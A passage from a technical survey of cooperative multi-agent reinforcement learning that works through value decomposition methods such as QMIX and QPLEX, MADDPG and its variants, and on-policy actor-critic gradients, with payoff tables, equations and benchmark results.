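Setting $Q_1(A) = 0$, $Q_1(B) = 3$, $Q_2(A) = 0$ and $Q_2(B) = 2$ reproduces all four entries. This split works because the joint value rises by 3 when agent 1 switches to B, whatever agent 2 does.

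Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a table without this property:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

Here agent 1's switch from A to B adds 1 if agent 2 plays A and 7 if agent 2 plays B. If all four joint actions count equally, the sum of per-agent values with the smallest squared error gives −1.5 for (A, A), 2.5 for each mixed pair and 6.5 for (B, B). Both agents would still choose B, but the estimate of their reward is 1.5 too low.

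The underestimate can lead to a bad decision one step earlier. In an experiment by Rashid and colleagues, agent 1 first chooses whether the team will play this game or one that always gives a reward of 7. After 5,000 episodes of random exploration, VDN valued (B, B) at 6.51, so agent 1 chose the certain 7 over the available 8. Hidden information did not cause this failure, and neither did changes in a team-mate's behaviour, since both agents acted at random throughout training.

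However, the fit depends on how the agents behave. If each agent chose B nine times in ten, the best-fitting sum would value (B, B) at 7.94, which is high enough for the agents to choose correctly at the first step. The joint value takes every agent's action as input, but when a sum cannot fit the rewards, its errors depend on which joint actions the team tries, so some of the non-stationarity of independent learning remains.

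### QMIX bends the sum

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues first published in 2018, replaces the sum with a learned function that must be monotonic in each agent's value:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Raising one agent's value never lowers the joint value $Q_{tot}$. Starting from any joint action, the agents can therefore switch one at a time to their individually best actions without reducing $Q_{tot}$, so those actions together maximise it and IGM holds.

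A small neural network, the mixing network, computes the function. If $\mathbf{q}$ is the vector of the agents' values for their chosen actions, then

$$Q_{tot} = \mathbf{w}_2(s)^\top \, \sigma\big(W_1(s)\,\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}_1(s)\big) + b_2(s), \qquad W_1, \mathbf{w}_2 \geq 0$$

Separate networks, called hypernetworks, produce the weights and biases from the true state $s$. Taking the absolute value of the weights keeps them non-negative, while the biases can have either sign. Feeding the state through the hypernetworks lets it affect the joint value freely, whereas the non-negative weights would restrict its influence if it were an input alongside the agents' values.

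This network can fit the second table. With $Q_i(A) = 0$ and $Q_i(B) = 1$ for both agents, the function $Q_1 + Q_2 + 6\max(0, Q_1 + Q_2 - 1)$ is monotonic and gives 0, 1, 1 and 8. In the two-step game, QMIX learned the correct values and received a reward of 8.

For the activation function $\sigma$, Rashid and colleagues use an exponential linear unit, which still has a gradient below zero. They advise against the common rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for any negative input. Negative agent values tend to stay negative after multiplication by non-negative weights, so a ReLU could cut off the gradient to every agent at once. The simplified mixer in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a ReLU, so it carries this risk. The textbook also mentions softplus, a smooth function with positive outputs, as an alternative to the absolute value for keeping the weights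 non-negative.

Training follows the pattern of VDN. The buffer $\mathcal{D}$ stores whole episodes, now including the true states, and the algorithm minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}^{\theta^-}(\mathbf{h}', s', \mathbf{a}') - Q_{tot}^{\theta}(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\big)^2\Big]$$

The target networks include old copies of the agents' networks, the mixer and the hypernetworks. After training, each agent acts greedily on its own $Q_i$, without the mixer or the state.

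### When the best action depends on a team-mate's

QMIX cannot represent every joint value exactly, because monotonicity requires each agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever its team-mates do at that moment. Even Dec-Tiger does not meet this requirement. When the tiger's position is known and the team-mate opens the treasure door, an agent does best to open it too, for a reward of +20. But if the team-mate opens the tiger's door, the agent does better to open that door as well, because the reward is −50 instead of the −100 for opening the treasure door.

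This conflict is harmless because it only involves joint actions that the team should avoid anyway. The best monotonic fit keeps +20 for opening the treasure door together and assigns about −90 to each of the five joint actions in which at least one agent opens the tiger's door.

Son and colleagues constructed a harder case:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
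| Agent 1 plays A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

A is the best action if the team-mate also plays A and the worst otherwise. After 20,000 steps of random exploration, the greedy actions of both VDN and QMIX earned 0 instead of 8. QMIX had learned a value of about −8 for every joint action involving A.

*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same table to argue that QMIX would fail even with complete exploration and perfect optimisation. The arithmetic does not support this for these rewards. The paper gives QMIX's solution as −12 for the five joint actions involving A and 0 for the rest, which has a total squared error of 400. Assigning 8 to (A, A) and −6 to everything else is also monotonic, has an error of 288 and leads to the right choice. The solution that QMIX reached in Son and colleagues' experiment has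 an error of about 320, so training had not reached the best fit available. The general argument is still correct, because if the reward for (A, A) were 6 instead of 8, the best monotonic fit would lead both agents away from A.

QTRAN, weighted QMIX and QPLEX each loosen the restriction. QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ together with a VDN-style sum. Its loss pushes the sum, plus a correction $V(\mathbf{h})$, to equal the joint value at the greedy joint action and to be at least as high everywhere else. When both conditions hold, no other joint action can have a higher joint value than the greedy one. Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixer but weights the errors in the loss. Its optimistic version gives full weight to errors where the mixer underestimates a joint action and less weight to the rest, so the fit favours joint actions that might be the best.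 A separate, unrestricted network supplies the targets. QPLEX changes the mixer. It splits each $Q_i$ into the value of the agent's best action, $V_i$, and an advantage $A_i$, which is zero for that action and negative for the others. Leaving out a rescaling step, the joint value is $\sum_i V_i + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) A_i$, with every $\lambda_i$ positive. Since the $\lambda_i$ depend on the joint action, the mixer can lower each inferior joint action by a different amount, for example (A, B) by 20 and (B, B) by 8 in Son and colleagues' game.

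QPLEX can in principle represent every joint value that satisfies IGM. Amato points out that nobody has proved the same for QTRAN, although some readers have taken its proofs to show this. Training may still fail to find a solution that a method can represent. In a predator-prey task with eight agents and a penalty for trying to catch prey alone, Rashid and colleagues found that QPLEX and QMIX both failed, while both versions of weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN. However, weighted QMIX did worse than plain QMIX on one StarCraft map, partly because of the design of its unrestricted network.

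Theoretical results also support the wider class. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) analyses an idealised form of Q-learning and finds that it can diverge without bound when the joint value is a sum of per-agent values. With the full IGM class, the same procedure converges to the global optimum. The guarantee applies when observations are rich enough to identify the state, so it does not cover the general Dec-POMDP.

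*Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) keeps QMIX's architecture but allows negative mixing weights, so the mixer can fit payoff tables like Son and colleagues'. But with a negative weight, an agent's highest-valued action can lower the joint value, so the architecture no longer guarantees IGM and training has to achieve it.

### One observation, two states

The difficulties so far arise even when every agent sees the whole state. Zhou, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *PAC*, describe one that comes from hidden information. Their example has two states, and at each step the state changes with probability 0.5. Agent 1 receives the same observation in both, while agent 2 can tell them apart. The rewards are:

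| | State 1, agent 2 plays A | State 1, agent 2 plays B or C | State 2, agent 2 plays A | State 2, agent 2 plays B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Agent 1's Q-values must be the same in both states. If they rank B above A, a monotonic mixer must assign B a value at least as high as A's in both states, whatever agent 2 does. The mixer receives the true state, but it can only change the size of the gap between the two values. QMIX learned a value of 1.4 for (B, A) in state 2, where the reward is 4, and 1.1 in state 1, where the reward is −2. Weighted QMIX learned the correct value of 4 for (A, A) in state 1, but its value for (B, A) in state 2 was too low, at −1.6.

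PAC generates extra messages from the agents' observations and trains them to predict the best joint action. The value functions take these messages as input, so agent 1's values can differ between the two states, and PAC fits both 4s. Separate policy networks choose the actions without the messages, which keeps execution decentralised.

A more accurate joint value does not necessarily produce a better team, though. Agent 1 cannot choose A in one state and B in the other, because even with its memory it cannot tell which state it is in. Any decentralised policy can therefore earn at most 4 in one state and 0 in the other, an average of 2. Weighted QMIX's greedy actions already achieve this average, despite the large error in state 2, while QMIX's greedy actions average 1. PAC's values imply that the team could earn 4 in both states. If the algorithm used those maxima as targets for earlier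 steps, it would overvalue reaching this game.

Agent 1 lacks information it needs, so the problem would remain even if its team-mate stopped learning. QPLEX's flexible mixer could not remove it either, because no individual Q-functions satisfy IGM when agent 1's best action under the joint value depends on something only agent 2 can see.

### Why the true state does not mislead QMIX

Giving the true state to the mixer would be risky if the state influenced which actions the agents' Q-functions ranked highest, because training could then favour choices that depend on information the agents will lack. In Dec-Tiger, for example, the best joint action given the state is to open the treasure door immediately, but agents that have heard nothing yet should listen.

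Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined this risk. They noted that the theory behind these methods uses histories, while most implementations also use the state. When the joint value depends on the state, the IGM condition should apply to its average over the states that are possible given the joint history:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})\big] = \Big\langle \arg\max_{a_i} Q_i(h_i, a_i) \Big\rangle_{i}$$

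QMIX satisfies a stricter version. In every state, the best joint action under $Q_{tot}$ is the one that the agents' own functions select. The state can change how large the values are but not which joint action is best, so an average over states has the same best joint action, however likely each state is. This rigidity causes trouble in Zhou and colleagues' example, but here it gives QMIX a protection that state-based critics do not have in general.

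Marchesini and colleagues conclude that using the state adds no bias beyond what the mixer's restrictions already cause. Their proof also covers QPLEX, but not weighted QMIX, whose theory assumes that the agents see the state. In practice, QPLEX can no longer represent every joint value that satisfies IGM, because its usual implementation computes the mixing weights from the state instead of the joint history and so gives the same weights to any two joint histories that end in the same state.

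They then tested how much the state contributes by replacing it with random noise or a vector of zeros. The average returns on three battles in SMACLite, a lighter version of the StarCraft benchmark with a maximum return of 20, were:

| Battle | QMIX: state | QMIX: noise | QMIX: zeros | QPLEX: state | QPLEX: noise | QPLEX: zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 16.0 | 12.4 | 11.4 | 17.4 | 13.9 | 14.4 |
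| 5s10z | 15.8 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 17.1 |
| 7sz | 16.7 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 16.3 | 14.1 | 12.5 |

These runs used settings tuned for the versions with the state. When Marchesini and colleagues retuned the other versions on 5s10z, QMIX's return rose to 14.5 with noise and 14.7 with zeros, and QPLEX reached 18.0 and 18.3. Much of the apparent benefit of the state on that battle therefore came from the settings. But they report retuned results only for this battle, and on the other two the state was clearly better for both methods. Rashid and colleagues had also found that QMIX needed the state to perform consistently across StarCraft battles.

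Marchesini and colleagues' method, DuelMIX, restores QPLEX's lost generality by using the joint history as well as the state to combine the $V_i$. Each agent's network also learns $V_i$ and $A_i$ as separate outputs instead of deriving them from $Q_i$. They tested it on Box Pushing, a task in which two agents each see only the cell in front of them and earn 10 for pushing a small box to the goal or 100 for moving a large one there together. With the earlier decomposition methods, the agents wandered until one pushed a small box to the goal. With DuelMIX, both agents went straight to the small boxes and pushed them at the same time, but they still did not move the large box.

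## The case for off-policy actor-critic training: MADDPG

Value decomposition restricts the form of the joint value function because each agent has to choose its actions using its own component. In an actor-critic method, the actor chooses the actions, so the critic can be any function of the information available during training. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) introduced multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), the best-known off-policy method that uses this freedom. Unlike MADQN, MADDPG can also handle continuous actions.

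### The argument against learning alone

Lowe and colleagues object to both independent Q-learning and independent policy-gradient methods. Independent Q-learning suffers from non-stationarity, and its replay buffer fills with experience of team-mates whose behaviour has since changed. Independent policy-gradient methods can do without old data, but their updates become less reliable with every added agent, because the return depends on all the agents' actions while each agent's update relates the return only to that agent's own actions.

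A one-step game illustrates the second problem. Each of $n$ agents chooses 0 or 1, and agent $i$ chooses 1 with probability $p_i$, which starts at 0.5. The team receives a reward of 1 if every agent chooses 1, and nothing otherwise. After one play, the REINFORCE estimate of the gradient for $p_i$ is

$$\hat{g}_i = R(\mathbf{a}) \left( \frac{a_i}{p_i} - \frac{1 - a_i}{1 - p_i} \right)$$

The true gradient is $0.5^{\,n-1}$ for every agent, so each agent's probability of choosing 1 should rise. If every agent chooses 1, each agent's estimate is 2, which has the correct sign. Otherwise the reward is 0, so the estimate is 0 and the probabilities don't change. The probability of a step in the right direction is therefore $0.5^n$, which is 1 in 4 for two agents, 1 in 1,024 for ten and about one in a million for twenty.

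Lowe and colleagues state this result for a team that earns the reward whenever all its actions match, but their proof uses the version above. If matching on 0 also earned the reward, the true gradient at 0.5 would be zero, so no direction would be right. They also point out that the variance of the estimate falls as the team grows, but the true gradient falls faster than the estimate's standard deviation, and with ten agents it is only about 3% of it.

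The example is a good argument against sampled policy gradients but a weaker one for a fully centralised critic. In this game, a perfect critic of the joint action would return the reward, so using it would leave the gradient estimate unchanged. A perfect critic given only agent $i$'s action would average over the other agents' actions, so the agent would get a useful update every time it chose 1. MADDPG, however, uses its critic differently.

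### The algorithm

MADDPG extends deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a single-agent method. Each agent has a deterministic actor $\mu_i$, which maps its observation to one action, and a critic $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The critic's input $\mathbf{x}$ contains all the agents' observations and can include other information about the state. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Initialise an actor with parameters $\psi_i$ and a critic with parameters $\theta_i$ for each agent. Copy them into target networks with parameters $\psi_i^-$ and $\theta_i^-$, and create one replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$ for the team.
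2. At each step, let every agent take the action $a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$ plus some random noise for exploration. Store $(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{a}, r_1, \dots, r_n, \mathbf{x}')$ in $\mathcal{D}$.
3. For each agent $i$, draw a batch of $B$ transitions. Use the target actors to compute everyone's next action, $a_j' = \mu_j^-(o_j')$, and then the target

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \, Q_i^-(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_n')$$

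4. Adjust $\theta_i$ to reduce the critic loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_i) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{\mathcal{D}} \big( y_i - Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_n) \big)^2$$

5. Move $\psi_i$ in the direction of the deterministic policy gradient

$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J \approx \frac{1}{B} \sum_{\mathcal{D}} \nabla_{\psi_i} \mu_i(o_i) \, \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \Big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}$$

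   where the team-mates' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ come from the buffer.
6. Move the target networks a small fraction $\rho$ of the way towards the current ones: $\theta_i^- \leftarrow \rho \theta_i + (1 - \rho) \theta_i^-$, and likewise for $\psi_i^-$.

The published pseudocode prints the current observations in step 3. The target needs the next ones, which the code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses.

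Step 5 applies the chain rule. Suppose an actor computes a torque by multiplying its observation by a single parameter, currently 0.2. When it observes 2, the torque is 0.4. If the critic's value rises by 3 per unit of torque at that point, the gradient with respect to the parameter is 2 × 3 = 6, and a learning rate of 0.01 raises the parameter to 0.26 and the torque to 0.52. The actor learns which way to change its action without trying the alternatives, if the critic's slope is accurate.

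Separate critics let the agents have different rewards, so MADDPG also works in competitive games. When the agents share a reward, one critic is enough, and Amato presents the cooperative version with a single critic. The actors in the original experiments were reactive, but an actor can also take its history $h_i$ instead of its observation $o_i$.

MADDPG gives the critic every agent's actions mainly because, given these and the state, the probability of the next state does not depend on any agent's policy. The critic's environment is therefore stationary in this sense, although the values it must learn still change with the policies.

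Step 3 needs every agent's policy, which is easy to provide in a simulator. If these policies are unavailable, an agent can fit models of its team-mates' policies to their recorded actions. Lowe and colleagues found that this worked as often as using the true policies in a communication task, even though one model remained fairly inaccurate. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that the requirement comes from MADDPG's particular critic, not from centralised critics in general. A critic that estimates the value of a state, for instance, needs no next actions in its target.

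### Discrete actions and the Gumbel-softmax

The policy gradient in step 5 requires the critic's slope with respect to the action, but there is nothing between "left" and "right" along which to measure a slope. Lowe and colleagues therefore used the Gumbel-softmax estimator for discrete messages. The actor outputs a score $\zeta_k$ for each option $k$. Adding random noise $g_k$ from a Gumbel distribution to each score and taking the highest total is an exact way to sample from the softmax of the scores. The estimator replaces the hard choice with a smooth one:

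$$\tilde{a}_k = \frac{\exp\big((\zeta_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big((\zeta_m + g_m)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls the smoothing. If the noisy scores are 2, 1 and 0.5, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, while a temperature of 0.1 gives almost exactly 1, 0 and 0. An agent has to take a single action, so MADDPG uses a "straight-through" version, which passes the chosen action to the critic but computes the gradient as if it had passed the weights.

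This mismatch biases the gradient. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradient more variable, as *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) explains. An earlier benchmark study had found that MADDPG performed poorly in grid worlds and suggested the bias as a cause. To investigate this, Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, tested four alternatives to the usual estimator, which has a temperature of 1, on nine cooperative grid-world tasks.

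The best alternative estimator replaces the random noise with fixed adjustments that keep the chosen action's score ahead of the others. In a warehouse task with four robots, it raised the highest average return by 55%, from 2.68 to 4.16. In the largest foraging task, with four agents and five items of food, the return rose from 0.33 to 0.48. There was little difference on the easier tasks. Lowering the temperature alone also raised the foraging return, to 0.46, which supports the suspicion about bias. But the best estimator also aims to reduce variance, so its gains cannot all be attributed to correcting the original's bias.

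### The original experiments

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in a simulated two-dimensional world of moving particles. In the cooperative communication task, a speaker sees the colour of the target landmark and sends a message at every step. A listener sees three landmarks and receives the message, but does not know which landmark is the target. After 25,000 episodes of training, the results over ten runs were:

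| Training method | Episodes in which the listener reached the target | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 84.0% | 0.133 |
| Independent DDPG | 32.0% | 0.456 |
| Independent DQN | 24.8% | 0.754 |
| Independent TRPO, a policy-gradient method with limited step sizes | 20.6% | 1.573 |
| Independent actor-critic | 17.2% | 2.071 |
| Independent REINFORCE | 13.6% | 3.333 |

With the independent methods, the listener learned to ignore the messages and move to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the training signal was inconsistent, because the speaker gets a poor reward for sending the right message if the listener then goes the wrong way. Once the speaker's code is settled, the listener's current observation contains everything it needs, so lack of memory is not the cause.

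MADDPG's advantage was smaller in cooperative navigation, where agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding and can see one another's positions. With three agents, MADDPG averaged 0.209 collisions per episode and a distance of 1.767 from a landmark, compared with 0.375 and 1.858 for independent DDPG. With six agents, MADDPG averaged 1.366 collisions and independent DDPG 1.585, while their distances were almost the same, at 3.345 and 3.350. These averages come from only three training runs.

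MADDPG also outperformed DDPG in the competitive tasks. Its predators touched DDPG-trained prey 16.1 times per episode, compared with 10.3 touches by DDPG predators on MADDPG-trained prey. Training several policies for each agent and picking one at random for each episode made the agents stronger still against single-policy opponents.

### Critics that overestimate

Like Q-learning, MADDPG tends to overestimate values, although its targets contain no explicit maximum. The actor learns to choose actions with high critic values, including overestimated ones, and the critic's targets then use those actions.

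Ackermann, Osa and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics*, checked MADDPG's estimates in cooperative navigation against the returns from simulated rollouts. The estimates were too high on average, especially early in training. Not every run had the problem, but those that did ended much worse. Their method, MATD3, gives each agent two centralised critics and uses the lower estimate in the target:

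$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \min_{k = 1, 2} Q_{i,k}^-(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_n')$$

MATD3 computes its targets from the lower of two critics' estimates, which tends to underestimate values rather than overestimate them. Underestimation is less harmful because the actors learn to avoid underrated actions, so those values rarely enter later targets. MATD3 also updates the actors once for every two critic updates and adds noise to the target actions, though the noise made no clear difference.

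Over 20 runs, MATD3 learned cooperative navigation faster than MADDPG and ended with a better return in cooperative communication. It did worse than MADDPG in a task where a speaker and listener had to keep a message secret from an adversary. The pair benefits from quickly changing how it encodes the message, and MATD3's delayed actor updates slowed those changes.

Ackermann and colleagues also split a simulated four-legged robot between two agents. Each controlled two legs and saw the positions of the other two, but not their velocities or the forces on them. MATD3 usually learned to walk and did better than MADDPG. Independent learners with the same double-critic method failed in all six runs. This is good evidence for centralised critics, although they tuned the settings for the centralised methods and took the independent learners' settings from earlier single-agent work.

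### Critics that grow with the team

MADDPG has one critic per agent, and each critic takes in every agent's observation and action, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the computation in the critics' first layers. Lowe and colleagues suggested limiting each critic to an agent's neighbourhood. Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026) tested this in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* by including only the $k$ nearest agents in each critic's input. The number of distance calculations needed to find the neighbours still grows with the square of the team size, but these take far less computation than passing long inputs through a network. In their timing tests, the speed advantage over MADDPG widened beyond 45 agents.

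Limiting each critic to the two nearest neighbours did not reduce the reward in cooperative navigation with three to nine agents. The improvement was largest with five agents and shrank as the team grew further, and Jensen and Goppelsroeder expect the missing information to eventually make this approach worse than MADDPG. Distance is also a poor guide to relevance in some tasks. For example, a listener's only relevant team-mate may be the speaker, but the listener's critic could leave the speaker out if it is far away.

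### Actors and critics without memory

*R-MADDPG for Partially Observable Environments and Limited Communication* (Wang, Everett and How, 2020) adds recurrent layers to the actor, the critic or both. It tests the three versions on a task in which two agents must reach a goal at the same time. Each agent sees its own position and the goal, but learns the other's position only if the other sends a message. The pair can send 20 messages in an episode of about 100 steps.

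When the agents always knew each other's positions, plain MADDPG and all three recurrent versions performed similarly. With limited messages, plain MADDPG and the version with only a recurrent actor didn't learn to approach the goal, let alone arrive together. Both versions with a recurrent critic learned the task, and results varied less when the actor was recurrent too. Even when plain MADDPG had enough messages for both agents to communicate at every step, it did worse than the fully recurrent version.

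MADDPG's inability to remember earlier observations, which Wang and colleagues blame for its failure, cannot be the whole explanation. Each agent always saw its own position and the goal, so a reactive policy could have reached the goal, even if not at the right time. The critic received both agents' observations, which together included both positions, so the recurrent critic must have helped training in some way other than by recovering a hidden position.

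### Updates that rely on team-mates' old actions

In MADDPG's policy gradient, only the learning agent's action comes from its current policy. Its team-mates' actions come from the replay buffer and may be very different from what they would do now. *FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the danger with a game in which each of two agents picks a number. The reward rises along a narrow diagonal path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and everywhere else the agents receive a penalty that grows with distance from (0, 0). An agent that leaves 0 does badly unless its partner moves with it, and few of the partner's stored actions will match. MADDPG quickly got stuck at a poor solution in this game.

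FACMAC takes all the actions from the current policies when it computes the gradient:

$$\nabla_\psi J = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \nabla_\psi \boldsymbol{\mu} \, \nabla_{\boldsymbol{\mu}} Q_{tot}\big(\mathbf{h}, s, \mu_1(h_1), \dots, \mu_n(h_n)\big) \Big]$$

With this change alone, MADDPG found the best joint action in the game. The benefit must come from evaluating the critic's partial derivatives at the team's current actions. Peng and colleagues say that optimising the joint action, instead of each agent's action separately, also helps, but for a differentiable critic the joint gradient is made up of the same partial derivatives that separate updates would use at the same point.

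FACMAC also replaces MADDPG's critic with one that combines per-agent values through a QMIX-style mixing network. This keeps each agent's part of the critic small. Since the actors choose the actions, the mixer need not satisfy IGM and can be non-monotonic. A non-monotonic mixer solved the number-picking game and a predator-prey task in which the monotonic version and MADDPG both failed. But it did clearly worse than the monotonic mixer on the harder StarCraft battles.

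Peng and colleagues tested FACMAC's two changes to MADDPG, a mixed critic and a gradient that uses team-mates' current actions instead of replayed ones, separately on two StarCraft battles. The mixed critic improved on MADDPG in both battles, even with replayed actions. Using current actions helped MADDPG in the easier battle. In the harder one, MADDPG learned nothing useful with either gradient, and FACMAC needed both changes to do well.

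The FACMAC paper also compares FACMAC with a value-based method that uses the same mixer and searches for good continuous actions by repeated sampling. The two performed similarly on continuous predator-prey and robot-control tasks, so the structure of the critic seems to have mattered more there than whether the agents had separate actors. But in a StarCraft battle with 24 agents, FACMAC won every test game, while QMIX was still performing poorly after two million steps.

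### MADDPG in recent work

Amato wrote in 2024 that MADDPG was no longer widely used, although researchers had adopted many of its ideas. It remains familiar in applied fields. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes it as a prominent algorithm, and *A Survey on DRL based UAV Communications and Networking* (Zhao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes it among the methods for drone networks.

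Recent tests of the original algorithm have gone badly. Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik (2025), in *CAMAR*, had teams of 8 or 32 agents move to individual goals past obstacles, with each agent seeing only nearby objects. They trained three algorithms with both independent and centralised critics. The share of agents that reached their goals on randomly generated maps was:

| Algorithm | Independent critics | Centralised critic |
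|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 33.5% | 4.1% (MADDPG) |
| Soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that also rewards randomness in the policy | 11.5% | 28.1% |
| PPO | 41.0% | 83.0% (MAPPO) |

The PPO methods trained for 20 million steps and the others for two million, so the rows are not directly comparable. Training length was the same within each row, and DDPG was the only algorithm that performed worse with a centralised critic. Pshenitsyn and colleagues attribute this to the critic's long input and the difficulty of assigning credit when its target averages over the agents. Giving each agent its own critic did not help MADDPG, which still had a success rate of zero in an eight-agent test where independent DDPG reached 77%. Long inputs alone cannot explain the result either, since soft actor-critic improved with the same kind of centralised critic.

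*Dynamic one-time delivery of critical data by small and sparse UAV swarms* (2025) also found that MADDPG performed poorly with larger teams. MADDPG matched a baseline policy with one or three drones but not with five or more, while MAPPO roughly matched the baseline with up to five.

Two later methods keep MADDPG's centralised critic but change other parts of the algorithm. *HA-DiPO* (2026), which trains robots to carry loads together, uses the lower of two centralised critics' estimates, as MATD3 does. It computes targets with fresh actions and updates the actors one after another. *ICMAPE* (2026) keeps the deterministic policy gradient and relaxed discrete actions, but gives each actor its local history.

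*Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (2026) applies MADDPG's critic design to a single robot, with one actor for the arm and another for the gripper. The gripper's actor receives images only from the wrist camera, while the arm's actor also receives a side view. Both actors train with soft actor-critic and share a centralised critic that is needed only during training.

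## The case for on-policy actor-critic training: COMA, IPPO and MAPPO

On-policy actor-critic methods avoid the outdated experience in MADDPG's replay buffer by training only on newly collected data. Each batch reflects how the team-mates currently behave, and small policy updates keep the batch roughly accurate while the algorithm trains on it.

The simplest on-policy actor-critic method for multiple agents is independent actor-critic, which gives each agent an actor and a critic that take only that agent's own history as input. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) tested two versions. In one, the critic estimates $V_i(h_i)$ and the actor learns from the temporal-difference error. In the other, the critic estimates $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ and the actor learns from the chosen action's value minus the average action value under its policy.

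### Why separate updates can improve the joint policy

Each agent's update ignores its team-mates, so it isn't obvious that several such updates at once should help the team. In 2000, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, proved that they do follow the gradient of the joint return. Imagine a central trainer that sees every history and adjusts all the policies together. Its update for agent $i$ uses the gradient of the log-probability of the joint action. Since the joint policy is a product, this is

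$$\nabla_{\psi_i} \log \boldsymbol{\pi}(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \nabla_{\psi_i} \sum_j \log \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j) = \nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

Only agent $i$'s term depends on $\psi_i$. All agents receive the same reward, so each can compute its part of the central trainer's update from its own history.

This partly answers the objection that independent learners face a non-stationary environment. A Q-learner's estimates go out of date when its team-mates' policies change, but a return sampled from the current joint policy reflects their current behaviour. But the agents must update simultaneously and use fresh data. The proof also uses sampled returns, and an inaccurate critic can bias the gradient. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Bono, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2018) later established a policy gradient theorem for Dec-POMDPs that allows a centralised critic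 during training.

Even with the correct gradient, the method only finds a local optimum, a joint policy that no small change can improve. Peshkin and colleagues showed that some local optima are not Nash equilibria, because one agent could do better by making a large change. They also argued that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum, but their proof only considers changes by one agent at a time. If the return near an equilibrium varies as $-x^2 - y^2 + 3xy$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two agents' changes, either agent lowers the return by changing alone, but equal changes by both raise it.

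### Baselines and advantages

Noise is the larger practical problem. In Lowe and colleagues' game, for example, ten agents rarely receive a useful update. On-policy methods use several techniques to reduce this noise.

The oldest is to subtract a baseline $b$, which leaves the average gradient unchanged because

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \, b \, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b \, \nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) = b \, \nabla 1 = 0$$

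This works as long as $b$ does not depend on agent $i$'s own action. $b$ is usually the expected return $V$, and the difference $A = Q - V$ is called the advantage. If two actions lead to returns of 101 and 99, subtracting a baseline of 100 leaves +1 and −1. The baseline removes the variation that comes from the agent's situation rather than its action.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) reduces the noise from later events. It combines the temporal-difference errors of the current and following steps:

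$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat{V}(x_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(x_t)$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses one reward and then relies on the critic, so it has little noise but includes the critic's errors. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate critic values cancel, leaving the sampled return minus the baseline. A common choice is $\lambda = 0.95$ with $\gamma = 0.99$. With these values, a temporal-difference error 20 steps later has a weight of about 0.29, compared with 0.82 if $\lambda$ were 1.

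GAE doesn't separate one agent's contribution from another's. If all the agents share a centralised critic of the state, they all get the same advantage, including those whose actions made things worse.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

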